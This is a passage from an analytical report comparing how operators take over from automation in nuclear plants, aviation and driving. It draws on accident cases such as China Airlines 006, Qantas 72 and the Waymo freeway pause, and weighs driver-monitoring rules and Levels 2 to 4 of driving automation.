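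The classes are defined by shares of drivers, so using them avoids designing for the average driver. In the worked example, older drivers who were reading took over in a mean of 4.3 seconds, but it would have taken 6.7 seconds for 90% of them to do so and 10.3 seconds for 99%. The standard does not prescribe this calculation, and a driver who takes over in time may still not avoid harm. The calculation does show how much longer than average the slowest drivers can take.

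ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while its companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from design limits. The Ford crashes fall mainly under ISO 21448. A controllability judgement is only as accurate as its assumption about what the driver is doing. If engineers assume the driver is watching the road, they may rate a hazard C1 when it should be C3 for someone looking at a navigation screen.

### Why the figures are not directly comparable

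| Design rule | Time | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| ONR, nuclear plants | About 30 minutes | How long safety systems must work without help |
| Process-plant convention in Bridges | 10 to 20 minutes | How long an operator may take to complete a known response, with one failure assumed in ten |
| FAA, autopilot malfunctions | 1 to 4 seconds | How long a test pilot waits before correcting a simulated failure |
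| ISO 26262, cars | No fixed time | What share of drivers could avoid harm |

The nuclear figure of thirty minutes and the aviation figure of four seconds cover different tasks, so they don't show how quickly operators in one field think compared with those in the other. The nuclear figure includes time to choose between many possible faults in a complicated plant. The aviation figure is for levelling an aircraft after a sudden movement, which a pilot can begin without knowing the cause. A pilot might need several minutes to diagnose conflicting instruments, and a control-room operator might be as quick as a pilot when pressing an emergency stop.

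The failure probabilities are also hard to compare, because the process-plant figure of one in ten is a deliberately cautious round number for ordinary alarms, while the NRC's one in 100 was an assumption for a cost estimate. The difference between them is not evidence that nuclear operators are ten times more reliable than process-plant operators.

A rule can still mislead when someone applies it to the wrong task, as happened with MCAS. The aviation rule for sudden failures allows almost no time for diagnosis, and the MAX crews needed that time.

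### Whether aviation gives minutes only at altitude

In Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits*, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner says that airline pilots usually have several minutes to respond if something goes wrong, because they may be eight miles up. They also have checklists and each other's help. A driver, he says, has one second when something appears in front of the car.

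Pilots have less time to respond during takeoff and landing than in cruise. The delay assumed in the certification rule shrinks from three seconds in cruise to none just before touchdown, and the crew in the Turkish Airlines crash had about half a minute. The time available to a pilot on a low approach may be closer to a driver's than to that of a pilot in cruise.

Altitude gives pilots time only while they have control of the aircraft or can still recover it. Flight 182 fell from about 10,700 feet in roughly 23 seconds, and the crew of Flight 447 had at most about a minute and a half, despite starting at 35,000 feet.

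Casner's figure of one second is also too short for many car crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in more than half of the Tesla Autopilot crashes for which NHTSA could estimate this time. One second is more realistic for a child running into the road than for a car stopped on a straight motorway. The driver in the San Antonio crash had about a third as much time as the Turkish crew.

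His general point still holds for cruise, where an aircraft that stays stable can keep flying while the crew deals with the problem, as in the 13 earlier cases of lost speed readings. A driver whose car is heading for an obstacle does not have that time.

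## Coupling, backup and training in the three fields

Operators have slack if they have extra time, can try something else, or can bring everything to a stop while someone works out what happened. Any of these reduces the harm from a late or wrong response. The table applies Perrow's criteria for coupling to the three fields and adds a row for the safe state. Perrow left cars off his chart, so the driving column extends his scheme.

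| | Car in traffic | Airliner in cruise | Airliner on approach | Refinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room for delay | Seconds | Often minutes, if the aircraft stays stable | Half a minute or less | Hours, then minutes |
| Slack | The gap ahead and any free lane | Height and speed | Little of either | Empty space in vessels |
| Other routes to safety | Brake or steer | Descend, divert or fly by hand | Abandon the landing and climb | Cut the feed, recirculate or send material to the flare |
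| Safe state | Stopped, clear of traffic | Only on the ground | Only on the ground | Shut down, with hazardous material still inside |

A car can reach its safe state, a standstill, quickly and without the driver having to diagnose anything first. Full braking on a dry road from 74.7 mph, the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, takes about 3.6 seconds. But a car that stops in a live lane becomes a hazard to everyone behind it, as the Honda in San Antonio did.

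Drivers also set part of the coupling themselves. If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the one behind can avoid a collision when:

gap ≥ speed × response time

At 70 mph, a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds needs a gap of 154 feet. A longer gap loosens the coupling to a moving car ahead but does not help when the automation fails to detect a stationary car.

An airliner cannot stop in the air, and it becomes more tightly coupled as it descends. In cruise it has altitude to lose and can divert. On approach the main alternative to landing is to climb away, and the engines may need several seconds to produce enough thrust.

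A refinery's vessels give it slack for as long as they have room:

time until overflow = empty space / (inflow − outflow)

A vessel with 1,000 gallons of space left takes 100 minutes to fill at a net inflow of 10 gallons a minute, but less than four minutes at 260 gallons a minute, the rate of flow into Toledo's fuel-gas drum during draining. Once full, a vessel stops acting as a buffer and passes the flow on to the next one. The trouble at Toledo began the evening before the fire, but naphtha reached a furnace only 39 minutes after an operator opened the valve.

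A refinery can reach a safe state by shutting down, but doing so costs money and disturbs connected units. Shutting down helps only if people are willing to do it while there is still time, and at Toledo they waited too long.

### China Airlines 006: slack from altitude

On February 19, 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board, was at 41,000 feet northwest of San Francisco. Turbulence made its speed fluctuate, and the automation reduced thrust and then restored it. The rightmost engine did not speed up with the other three. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the clock times behind this sequence:

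| Minutes and seconds after thrust became uneven | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Three engines speed up and the fourth lags |
| 1:32 | The fourth engine flames out |
| 2:33 | The autopilot has turned the control wheel as far left as it can |
| 3:01 | The first officer asks air traffic control for a lower altitude |
| 3:20 | The captain releases the altitude hold to descend and regain speed |
| 3:40 | He disconnects the autopilot, with the aircraft banked 64° to the right |
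| 3:51 | A controller clears the descent, but nobody replies |
| 4:13 | The aircraft passes 30,000 feet |
| 6:03 | It is flying steadily again near 9,600 feet |

The autopilot was working as designed. It could use the ailerons and spoilers on the wings but not the rudder, which is the proper control for uneven thrust. The procedure in the captain's training manual was to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, and only then to disconnect the autopilot. The captain applied no rudder before losing control.

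The captain knew about the engine problem and was watching the airspeed fall. For the first two and a half minutes the aircraft stayed almost level, and the best clue was the position of the control wheel, which he was not holding. The attitude display then showed a growing bank for most of a minute, beside the airspeed indicator he was looking at. The NTSB named his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and his overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

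After the disconnection, the aircraft rolled through a full circle with its nose as much as 69 degrees down. The pilots became disoriented in cloud and thought their attitude displays had failed, although the evidence did not support this. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. The dive tore off parts of the tail, but only two people were seriously injured.

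The aircraft lost about 31,500 feet, so the same dive from 30,000 feet would have ended in the sea, though this comparison is rough because aircraft handle differently in denser air. The height gave the crew more than two minutes, but they also needed something to correct their mistaken understanding of the situation. If the cloud had reached the surface, the extra height might not have saved them. Air France 447 also began its fall with plenty of height, but at night, and its crew never recognised the stall.

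### Qantas 72: a malfunction and a successful response

On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false values to other systems. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later, the flight computers abruptly pushed the nose down.

ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the report from Australia's transport accident investigator, found a malfunction in the data unit and a design limit in the computers. The computers compared angle-of-attack values from all three units. If one of the two values they relied on suddenly differed from the others, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds, but they could not handle false values that recurred 1.2 seconds apart.

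The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the computers caused another, in which the aircraft lost 400 feet, and the captain responded the same way.

Stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, and the crew could not silence them. Fault messages returned as fast as the pilots cleared them. According to the ATSB, the crew decided that the message display no longer gave them useful information. The captain flew by hand using the standby instruments, while the other two pilots handled communications and failed systems. They also phoned the airline's maintenance staff in Sydney, who suggested switching off one computer, but this did not stop the warnings. The aircraft landed at Learmonth 50 minutes after the first dive.

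The ATSB called the crew's responses timely and appropriate, but they do not show that an attentive operator can overcome any malfunction. The computers' nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, and the ATSB thought this design limitation was very unlikely to cause a worse outcome. The captain also had working standby instruments, and the aircraft soon responded to his controls. He could tell which way to pull from the unmistakable movement, whereas the China Airlines autopilot had masked the growing problem.

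Even an immediate response came too late to prevent injuries in the cabin. The first dive threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt to the ceiling, and 12 people were seriously injured. A fastened seat belt is a backup that works even if nobody notices the failure.

### What each kind of backup can do

A second person helps most when they are likely to notice what the first has missed:

chance both miss = chance the first misses × chance the second misses when the first has

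Two pilots provide less protection than multiplying their separate error rates suggests, because the same checklist or warning light can occupy the whole crew, as on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951. If each pilot misses one problem in ten and their lapses are unrelated, one problem in 100 will be missed by both. If the second pilot misses half of the problems that the first misses, that rises to one in 20.

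On China Airlines 006, the first officer noticed the falling speed and the bank and mentioned both. Relief crew who have to walk to the controls are useful as backup only while the aircraft is stable. On this flight, the relief flight engineer had come forward to help and the relief captain was on his way when the forces of the dive threw one back into a seat and the other to the floor.

A second pilot can also make matters worse. In a 2014 accident that the ATSB investigated, a captain took hold of the controls but did not announce it until five or six seconds later. By then, his nose-up input had combined with the first officer's and overloaded the aircraft. The tail suffered significant damage, and a cabin crew member broke a leg.

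Air traffic controllers can clear the airspace and arrange help on the ground, but they cannot fly the aircraft, and they know only what the crew tells them. The China Airlines first officer asked for a descent without mentioning the engine or declaring an emergency. The controller took 50 seconds to approve it, then called six times without an answer. The crew of Qantas 72 had time to explain their problem, and after they did, controllers quickly approved a direct route to Learmonth.

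An automatic trip can stop a plant process without anyone understanding the problem. It suits processes that are safer stopped, but it works only if the sensor and valve work and engineers have foreseen the hazard. Toledo's fuel-gas drum had no such trip.

Emergency braking is the closest equivalent in a car. It can act in the last second, but only if its software detects an obstacle with enough confidence, and it did not help the Ford drivers. Measuring a level in a plant is simpler than recognizing an obstacle with a car's camera.

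An airliner has no emergency stop. The closest equivalent is software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits. On Qantas 72, the computers running this software caused the dives, an example of Perrow's warning that safeguards can create new kinds of accident. But this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, so it is weak evidence against having such software.

### Selection, training and recurrent checks

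Airlines select their pilots, train them on a particular type of aircraft and keep testing them. All three Qantas pilots had passed a proficiency check within the previous 11 weeks and held current medical certificates. Most private drivers pass one test, often decades before they buy a car with Level 2 automation, and nobody checks whether they understand it. Plant operators fall between pilots and drivers. Nuclear operators practise emergencies on simulators, but the crew at Toledo had never practised the upset they faced.

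Passing a check is little evidence that an operator can handle situations the check leaves out. The China Airlines captain had nearly 15,500 flying hours, had passed two simulator checks in the previous 13 months and had practised engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial 747 training. But the airline's simulator course did not include recovery from unusual attitudes, such as the dive that followed when he mishandled the engine failure. The NTSB found that the courses at major US airlines were similar.

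Training also helps with some steps of a response more than others. It can teach a pilot which control to move and help a plant operator understand the process better. It is less effective at keeping people watchful, as the case of Uber's trained operator in Tempe suggests. Most of the car crashes described above began when the driver did not notice the hazard, so the gap in training between pilots and drivers may explain less than it appears to.

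### Whether aviation's lessons carry over to cars

Researchers were asking this before cars could steer themselves on motorways. In 1996, Stanton and Marsden, in *From Fly-by-Wire to Drive-by-Wire*, predicted that car makers would meet four problems already familiar from aviation:

- automation would bring fewer benefits than its designers expected;
- unreliable equipment would lose drivers' trust, while very reliable equipment would make them depend on it too much;
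- drivers would lose skills they no longer practised;
- poor designs would cause new errors, such as mistaking which mode was on.

They cited China Airlines 006 as an example of depending too much on reliable equipment, though they misdated it to 1989. They also questioned whether driving should copy aviation at all. They argued that pilots needed automation to do their work, but that there was little evidence that ordinary driving overloaded people. They preferred "co-operative" automation, which brakes or steers only if the driver does not, and which the driver can override. The machine then backs up the driver, which reverses their roles at Level 2.

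Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driving aviation forward*, later wrote that all four problems appeared to have arrived. They give examples, such as drivers who taped drink cans to the steering wheel to imitate their hands, but do not measure how common the problems are. They note that US regulators define the duties of the flying pilot and the monitoring pilot, while drivers of automated cars have no formal guidance of this kind. They argue that untrained drivers will confuse automation modes, since highly trained pilots still do.

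Banks and colleagues also reverse the usual question and ask what aviation could learn from cars. Their answer is shared control, in which person and machine work on the task together and either may adjust the balance of control. For example, a car might change lanes at the driver's request unless the manoeuvre looks unsafe. This arrangement is reasonable when both have good information. But Banks and colleagues also require the system to alert the operator to errors, which does not happen in a silent failure. They concede that shared control did not prevent overreliance in the fatal Tesla crash at Williston.

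Aviation offers more than one model for automating cars. In *Driving automation*, Young, Stanton and Harris contrast "hard" automation, which can overrule the operator, with "soft" automation, which the operator can overrule. They associate the first with Airbus and the second with Boeing. Hard protection would have blocked the control inputs needed for the China Airlines recovery, because they exceeded the aircraft's normal limits, but it might also have prevented the dive. Young, Stanton and Harris add that automation is more difficult on roads than in the sky, because controllers manage how aircraft interact, while drivers have to deal with whatever other people do.

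Stephen Casner, the NASA psychologist quoted on pilots' and drivers' response times, is more hopeful. He and a colleague argue that aviation had the same problems in the 1980s and overcame them largely by teaching pilots how automation works, how attention drifts and who remains in charge. They want drivers to learn the same things. For instance, drivers should know that drowsiness is a reason to leave the automation off, and should decide before setting out when to use it.

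Casner and his colleague rely mainly on the US airline crash rate, which stayed roughly level while warning systems and advanced autopilots spread, and fell to its present low only once this kind of training had become common. The timing fits, but better terrain warnings also entered service in the late 1990s, and a national crash rate cannot separate their effect from that of training. They also acknowledge studies in which conventional driver education had little effect on later crashes.

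These researchers all expect drivers to have the same problems with automation as pilots, though Stanton co-wrote three of the four papers, so the agreement is less independent than it looks. They disagree about whether to prepare people better for supervising automation or to give them a different job. The Volvo test-track experiment supports changing the job, because more than a quarter of its drivers crashed even though most of the group had received classroom training. Pilots get years of practice and checking rather than one lesson, but few private drivers are likely to get the same.

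### What accident files leave out

Accident files can easily miss successful responses. The China Airlines 747 had lost thrust on the same engine on two flights in the four days before its accident. Both crews descended, restarted the engine and carried on, and their success is on the public record only because the third flight nearly crashed. Someone who studied only accidents would count one loss of control from one such failure, but including the two earlier flights in the aircraft's logbook makes it one from three. The data fault on Qantas 72 also occurred on one earlier flight and one later flight, without causing a dive on either.

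Comparing accident rates across the three fields also requires a common measure of exposure. If cars and airliners crashed equally often per hour, an airliner at 480 mph would look eight times safer per mile than a car at 60 mph. Neither measure suits a refinery. The number of automation failures that required a response would suit all three fields, but it isn't available for any of them.

The same weakness affects comparisons within aviation. Young and colleagues sorted 25 accidents over about 20 years in which a modern Airbus or Boeing was damaged beyond repair:

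| | Related to automation | Not related | Share related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Boeing | 3 | 10 | 23% |

They suggest that hard automation may cause more trouble, but caution that they did not adjust for the number of aircraft or flights. The sample is also too small to support a firm conclusion. If the two makers did not differ, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 23% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

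The result also depends on how accidents are classified. One 757 crash in 1996, in which a faulty airspeed reading confused the crew, counts as related to automation, but another that year, in which faulty instruments confused the crew, does not. The Überlingen collision is also left out, although a controller's instruction conflicted with an automatic warning. Counting those two as related to automation would raise Boeing's share to 38%. Banks and colleagues repeat the finding about Airbus without the caution about exposure. They also label the 2009 crash near Buffalo as a Boeing accident, but the aircraft was a Bombardier turboprop.

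Investigators also ask different questions. After the Williston crash, NHTSA looked for a safety defect and, according to Banks and colleagues, blamed driver error, while the NTSB looked for a probable cause and included overreliance on the automation. For flight 447, Banks and colleagues contrast the BEA's attention to the crew with a later analysis by Salmon and others, who argued that the crew, cockpit and aircraft systems had together lost track of the situation. How often reports blame the operator therefore depends partly on who wrote them.

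Some of the contrast between drivers who do not notice a problem and plant operators who misdiagnose one may also come from the evidence available to investigators in each field. The Ford's cabin camera recorded where its driver was looking, so investigators could show that he had not noticed the Honda. The operators at Three Mile Island survived and explained what they had believed, which made a wrong diagnosis easier to identify. On China Airlines 006, the crew left the 30-minute voice recorder running until it had erased the emergency, so the NTSB had to reconstruct the captain's attention from his own account and the flight data.

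## What the comparison implies for each level of driving automation

Nuclear regulators leave fast-developing faults to automatic safety systems, and Bainbridge wanted the same for any failure that unfolds within seconds. Level 2 instead relies on the driver to catch silent failures, and the Ford driver in Philadelphia had about three seconds at most. Car makers can try to make drivers respond faster, warn them first, as Level 3 is meant to do, or stop depending on them, as at Level 4.

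### Whether hands-free Level 2 driving is safer

At the NTSB's March 2026 hearing on the Ford crashes, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that hands-free systems mainly add convenience and do not improve safety, according to the Florida radio station WDBO. She said that drivers using automated systems were much more likely than others to look at a phone or a screen. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, had reduced deaths, she said.

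Ford and other automakers reply that their systems do not replace the driver, who must be ready to take control at any time. Ford adds that its system monitors the driver's attention. That reply addresses who is responsible, but not whether the system prevents crashes. It is also hard to reconcile with a Ford commercial that Homendy showed, in which a mother in the driver's seat conducts an imaginary symphony with her eyes closed.

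Drivers who look away more will miss more hazards, but this alone does not prove Homendy's point. A car that holds its lane and keeps its distance may also prevent some crashes that a tired driver would have had:

change in crashes = crashes added by inattention − crashes prevented by the automation

To measure how hands-free driving affects crash rates, researchers need to compare matched groups of cars with and without it. Both groups also need emergency braking, or researchers will mistake the benefit of the brakes for a benefit of the hands-free system.

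### What driver monitoring can catch

The NTSB has recommended stricter driver monitoring in the United States, which has no clear government standards for these systems. Europe approves Level 2 cars under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver ignores the warnings, the car must stop.

Driver monitoring targets the problem in the San Antonio, Philadelphia and Tempe crashes, where the operators did not notice the hazard in time. It would help less with the Volvo drivers who watched an object in their lane and still hit it. According to the regulation's introduction, monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", and drivers tend to supervise less as a system gets better. Stricter monitoring is still worthwhile because so many of the crashes began with a driver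 looking elsewhere.

The UN rules have meanwhile let the automation do more. An adopted set of amendments, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), provides for manoeuvres that the car starts itself and for driving without prompts to hold the wheel. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules under which a car could overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on it elsewhere, including in cities. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from a European road-safety group, calls the technology risky. A further proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would allow hands-off driving on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

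GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway's representative welcomed the working party's improvements to driver monitoring but warned that driver assistance might come too close to automated driving. The objection is a good one, because drivers need more time to carry out the same duty when the car initiates a manoeuvre. A driver who decides to overtake has usually checked the mirror and knows why the car is moving sideways. If the car decides, the driver has to notice the manoeuvre, work out the reason for it and check the gap while it is happening.

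The Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Regulation 171 in April 2026. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch regulator sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check how it judged the risk of overreliance. Popa expected an EU-wide vote in October.

### Lower speeds and fewer roads

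A speed limit on the automation gives drivers more time to respond, even if their behavior doesn't improve. The next table applies the earlier stopping-distance method to Philadelphia, where the stopped cars were visible from 524 feet away.

| Speed | Time available to begin braking |
|---|---|
| 71 mph (the Ford's speed) | 3.2 s |
| 62 mph | 4.1 s |
| 55 mph | 5.0 s |
| 45 mph (the limit there) | 6.7 s |

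A cap at 62 mph would add only a second, but cars that meet the 2029 US braking standard will have to avoid hitting stationary vehicles when travelling at up to that speed, so a capped car would no longer depend on its driver alone. However, a car doing 62 mph on a fast motorway may obstruct the traffic behind it, and some owners would switch the system off and drive faster.

Restricting where the system works has been less effective than it sounds. Both Ford crashes happened on motorways that Ford had approved for hands-free driving. Motorways exclude pedestrians and crossing traffic, but not broken-down cars or roadworks. There were roadworks at the sites of the Ford crash in Philadelphia and the Xiaomi crash in Anhui. A car could hand back control before entering roadworks, but only if it detected them in time, and the Ford's stored map had the wrong speed limit for the Philadelphia site.

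### Sharing the steering

Another way to keep drivers attentive is to leave them part of the work. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) present a debate about two ways to divide it. In traded control, the person and the automation take turns, so a Level 2 driver watches while the car steers. In shared control, both control the car at once. The haptic version uses motors that push gently on the steering wheel or accelerator pedal, so the driver can feel the automation's input and push back without switching it off.

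Abbink argues that overreliance and loss of skill come from traded control, in which the human and the automation take turns, rather than from automation itself. He thinks aviation can manage with traded control because its crews are trained and have more time to respond. In an experiment he cites, the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing the steering with it stayed on the road, while those who had handed the steering over took it back too late. Abbink makes an exception for cars whose makers accept responsibility while the automation is on, for which he prefers traded control.

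De Winter replies that shared control brings small benefits and some of the same problems. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road strayed an average of 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering alone and 7.4 with shared steering. They also drove faster with shared steering, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, they stayed 1.3 centimetres closer to the centre but needed about 15% more distance to brake. In the same study, weakening the steering forces above a set speed solved this problem. De Winter also points out that designers of high-speed trains and nuclear plants keep the operator out of the control loop in critical situations because people can be slow and unreliable.

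Abbink's experiment tested the kind of failure that suits shared steering best. When lane-keeping fails, the force on the wheel changes and the driver's hands are already there, but the wheel feels no different when the car fails to detect a stationary vehicle. A haptic accelerator might help more there, since the driver's foot would be holding the speed. The Volvo experiment found no benefit from having hands on the wheel, though its drivers were only holding the wheel, not steering.

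The three agree that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones. That compromise would mean using traded control on a quiet motorway, where the San Antonio driver stopped watching. It seems better to choose by Abbink's own test of who has to answer for a failure. As long as drivers must respond unprompted, they need a reason to watch the road, and steering gives them one. But only a few studies have compared the two kinds of control directly, and drivers who bought a hands-free car may not want to go back to steering.

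### Level 3: the takeover period in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. UN treaty records show that it took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which made the system mainly a traffic-jam assistant. The next version raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes, according to *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW.

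If the car can't continue, it sends a takeover request and keeps driving while it waits:

| Time since the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Alert the driver and suspend any film or game on its own screens |
| By 4 s | Strengthen the warning |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin to stop, with the hazard lights on |
| Until standstill | Brake at no more than about 4 m/s² in normal circumstances |

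At speed *v*, in metres per second, the car therefore covers at least this distance if nobody responds:

distance = 10*v* + *v*² / (2 × 4)

That is about 200 metres from 60 km/h and 520 metres from 130 km/h. For an event it knows about beforehand, such as its motorway exit, the car must send the request early enough to stop before reaching it. If it detects roadworks or a fallen load much closer than that, it must send the request at once. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake by itself, as hard as necessary, so the driver is not the main protection against a crash.

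The regulation also addresses problems familiar from aviation. Taking hold of the wheel after a request switches the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road. When the system switches off, it must not drop into a lesser form of continuous assistance, which a driver could mistake for the full system.

Drivers may look away, but they have to stay in the seat, belted and awake. The car must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate movement, in the previous 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds it sends a takeover request. A driver who fell asleep could go 55 seconds without waking before the car began to stop. This is acceptable only because the car should be able to drive safely throughout.

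The weak point is a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit or the brakes, which could happen while the driver is reading. The car may then begin to stop immediately, but the regulation accepts that it may no longer meet all the requirements.

### Whether ten seconds is enough

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds to take over. By the illustrative curve fitted earlier to older drivers who were reading, about 1% would need longer, or nearly 7% in the more varied group. At Level 3, the car starts to stop if the driver doesn't take over in time, whereas a Level 2 driver who misses a silent failure may hit something.

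Liang and colleagues tested a shorter period, giving 57 participants seven seconds to avoid a crash scene ahead in each of nine simulated takeovers at 100 km/h. Heavier traffic led to harder braking and sharper steering. Drivers did best when they had about five or six seconds left after taking over. Adding the 2.72-second average from the meta-analysis suggests a period of eight or nine seconds, but a driver who takes seven seconds to respond would need 12 or 13.

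The result is less useful for setting a limit than it appears. All drivers had seven seconds to respond, so those with five or six left had responded in one or two. They may have done better because they were quicker or more skilled, not because they had more time. The automation had also been on for only 30 to 60 seconds before each request, and someone an hour into a film might need much longer.

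### The case for skipping Level 3

In *Thematic Issue*, an editorial on driving automation, Stanton writes that a system is the "worst of all worlds" if drivers must monitor it and stand ready to intervene. Monitoring can be harder than driving, and it does not free the driver to do anything else. This argument against automation applies more to Level 2 than to Level 3, where the car monitors the road.

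The specific objection to Level 3 is that drivers who have been doing something else may not be fit to take over. Stanton describes interviews with 12 human-factors scientists, some of whom thought drivers should stay in the control loop until automation could replace them completely. Abbink adds that even with 10 to 30 seconds of warning, drivers would lose skill and adapt their behaviour to the automation.

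Another study in the same issue gives Level 3 some support. Pampel and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either 5 or 50 seconds to resume control, and those with 50 seconds controlled the car better. Given enough time, drivers who had been playing a game on a tablet seemed better prepared than those told to watch the road. Stanton explains this by arguing that people's capacity for attention shrinks when they have little to do, which a game may prevent. If so, letting drivers look away is an advantage, but only if they get a long warning.

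The case for Level 3 depends largely on whether the car can detect when it has reached its limits, because nobody is watching the road and a person is even less likely to respond to a silent failure than at Level 2. A car that reliably detects trouble, and stops if nobody responds, already has much of what Level 4 requires. The person in the seat is then mainly useful for driving on afterwards, so that the car does not have to stop in a bad place. Skipping Level 3 makes sense if engineers can find a way to avoid such stops without a driver. Until they do, Level 3 with the safeguards in Regulation 157 looks like a better use of a human than hands-free Level 2, at least on the roads and at the speeds where the car can do all the driving.

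### Level 4: when stopping is dangerous

A Level 4 car usually reaches its minimal risk condition by stopping, but a stopped car can be in great danger, as two fatal crashes in October 2025 show. Both crashes involved Teslas using driver assistance, a Level 2 system. Reports around the start of September 2026 first made public that the system was connected with the crashes.

At about 9:25 p.m. on October 6, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 had stopped in the centre eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, when a lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry. The Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died. FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025) reported at the time that police said they did not know why the car had stopped. Just after 3 a.m. on October 31, a pickup hit another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona.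 Its driver also died.

Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matches the Florida crash to a report Tesla filed with NHTSA. The match is convincing because the city, month, model and fatal outcome agree, and the times are within minutes of each other. Tesla listed the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph, but redacted the description of the crash, the software version and whether the system was meant to work on that road. Popa says the Arizona filing gives the same status and speed.

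None of this establishes that the automation caused either stop. Electrek suggests that the Florida car may have braked for a nonexistent obstacle, a known problem with Autopilot, or that the driver may have had a medical emergency. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* adds that either driver could have fallen asleep and the system could then have stopped the car.

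To prevent similar crashes, it matters whether the car braked for nothing, which would be an automation failure, or stopped because the driver was unconscious, which would be a safeguard working as intended but in a dangerous place. Regulation 171 requires that second kind of stop. Tesla could probably determine which happened from the data it holds.

Whatever the cause, the drivers behind then had to respond. At 65 mph, the limit on that part of Interstate 4, a lorry covers 95 feet every second. Suppose its driver takes two seconds to respond and the lorry brakes at 0.5 g, a rough figure for a heavy vehicle:

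distance needed = 95 × 2 + 95² / (2 × 16.1) ≈ 470 feet

The driver also has to realise that the car ahead is not moving, which is hard in the dark. Automation in the approaching car may not help, since at high speeds Ford's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that has been stationary all along. A car that stops to reach a minimal risk condition can therefore create a situation that another car's automation is not designed to handle.

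Under Regulation 157, a car that can change lanes while stopping should choose the place that reduces the risk most, such as a hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. A Level 4 car needs to stop somewhere safer than its lane more often, because it may have nobody inside who can drive it away. It also needs enough working sensors, steering and brakes to get there after a failure.

### Waymo's freeway pause

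Before a car can decide to stop, it has to recognise that it should. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so at freeway roadworks in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo starts carrying passengers on California freeways |
| May 2026 | It pauses freeway rides after cars enter closed roadworks |
| June | It recalls nearly 3,900 cars |
| July | Freeway rides resume |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame |
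| November 6 | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |

These dates come from Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* and Kelety's (2026) *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. California's motor vehicle department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says the roadworks incident on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

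Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway roadworks in its June recall. Potter also reports Waymo's defence that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That is a strong overall record, but the figure averages all kinds of driving and doesn't show how the cars behave around roadworks at 65 mph. Freeway roadworks are a small part of the mileage, and the people working there have little protection.

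Andrew Hawkins, transport editor of The Verge, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that freeways are harder partly because delay becomes a big problem at 70 mph when a car asks remote staff for help. By Waymo's figures, the signal's round trip takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, in which a car at that speed travels 31 to 51 feet. The remote assistant's thinking time matters more, because the car travels 103 feet every second. So a faster connection would help only a little, and remote help can work at speed only if the car asks early or slows down first. It could not have helped the car that, as Hawkins described it, rolled into a construction site without braking, because a car that detects no problem does not ask for help.

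At Level 4, nobody in the car has a duty to respond when the automation fails, but other people on the road may have to. On November 6, a police officer swerved in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

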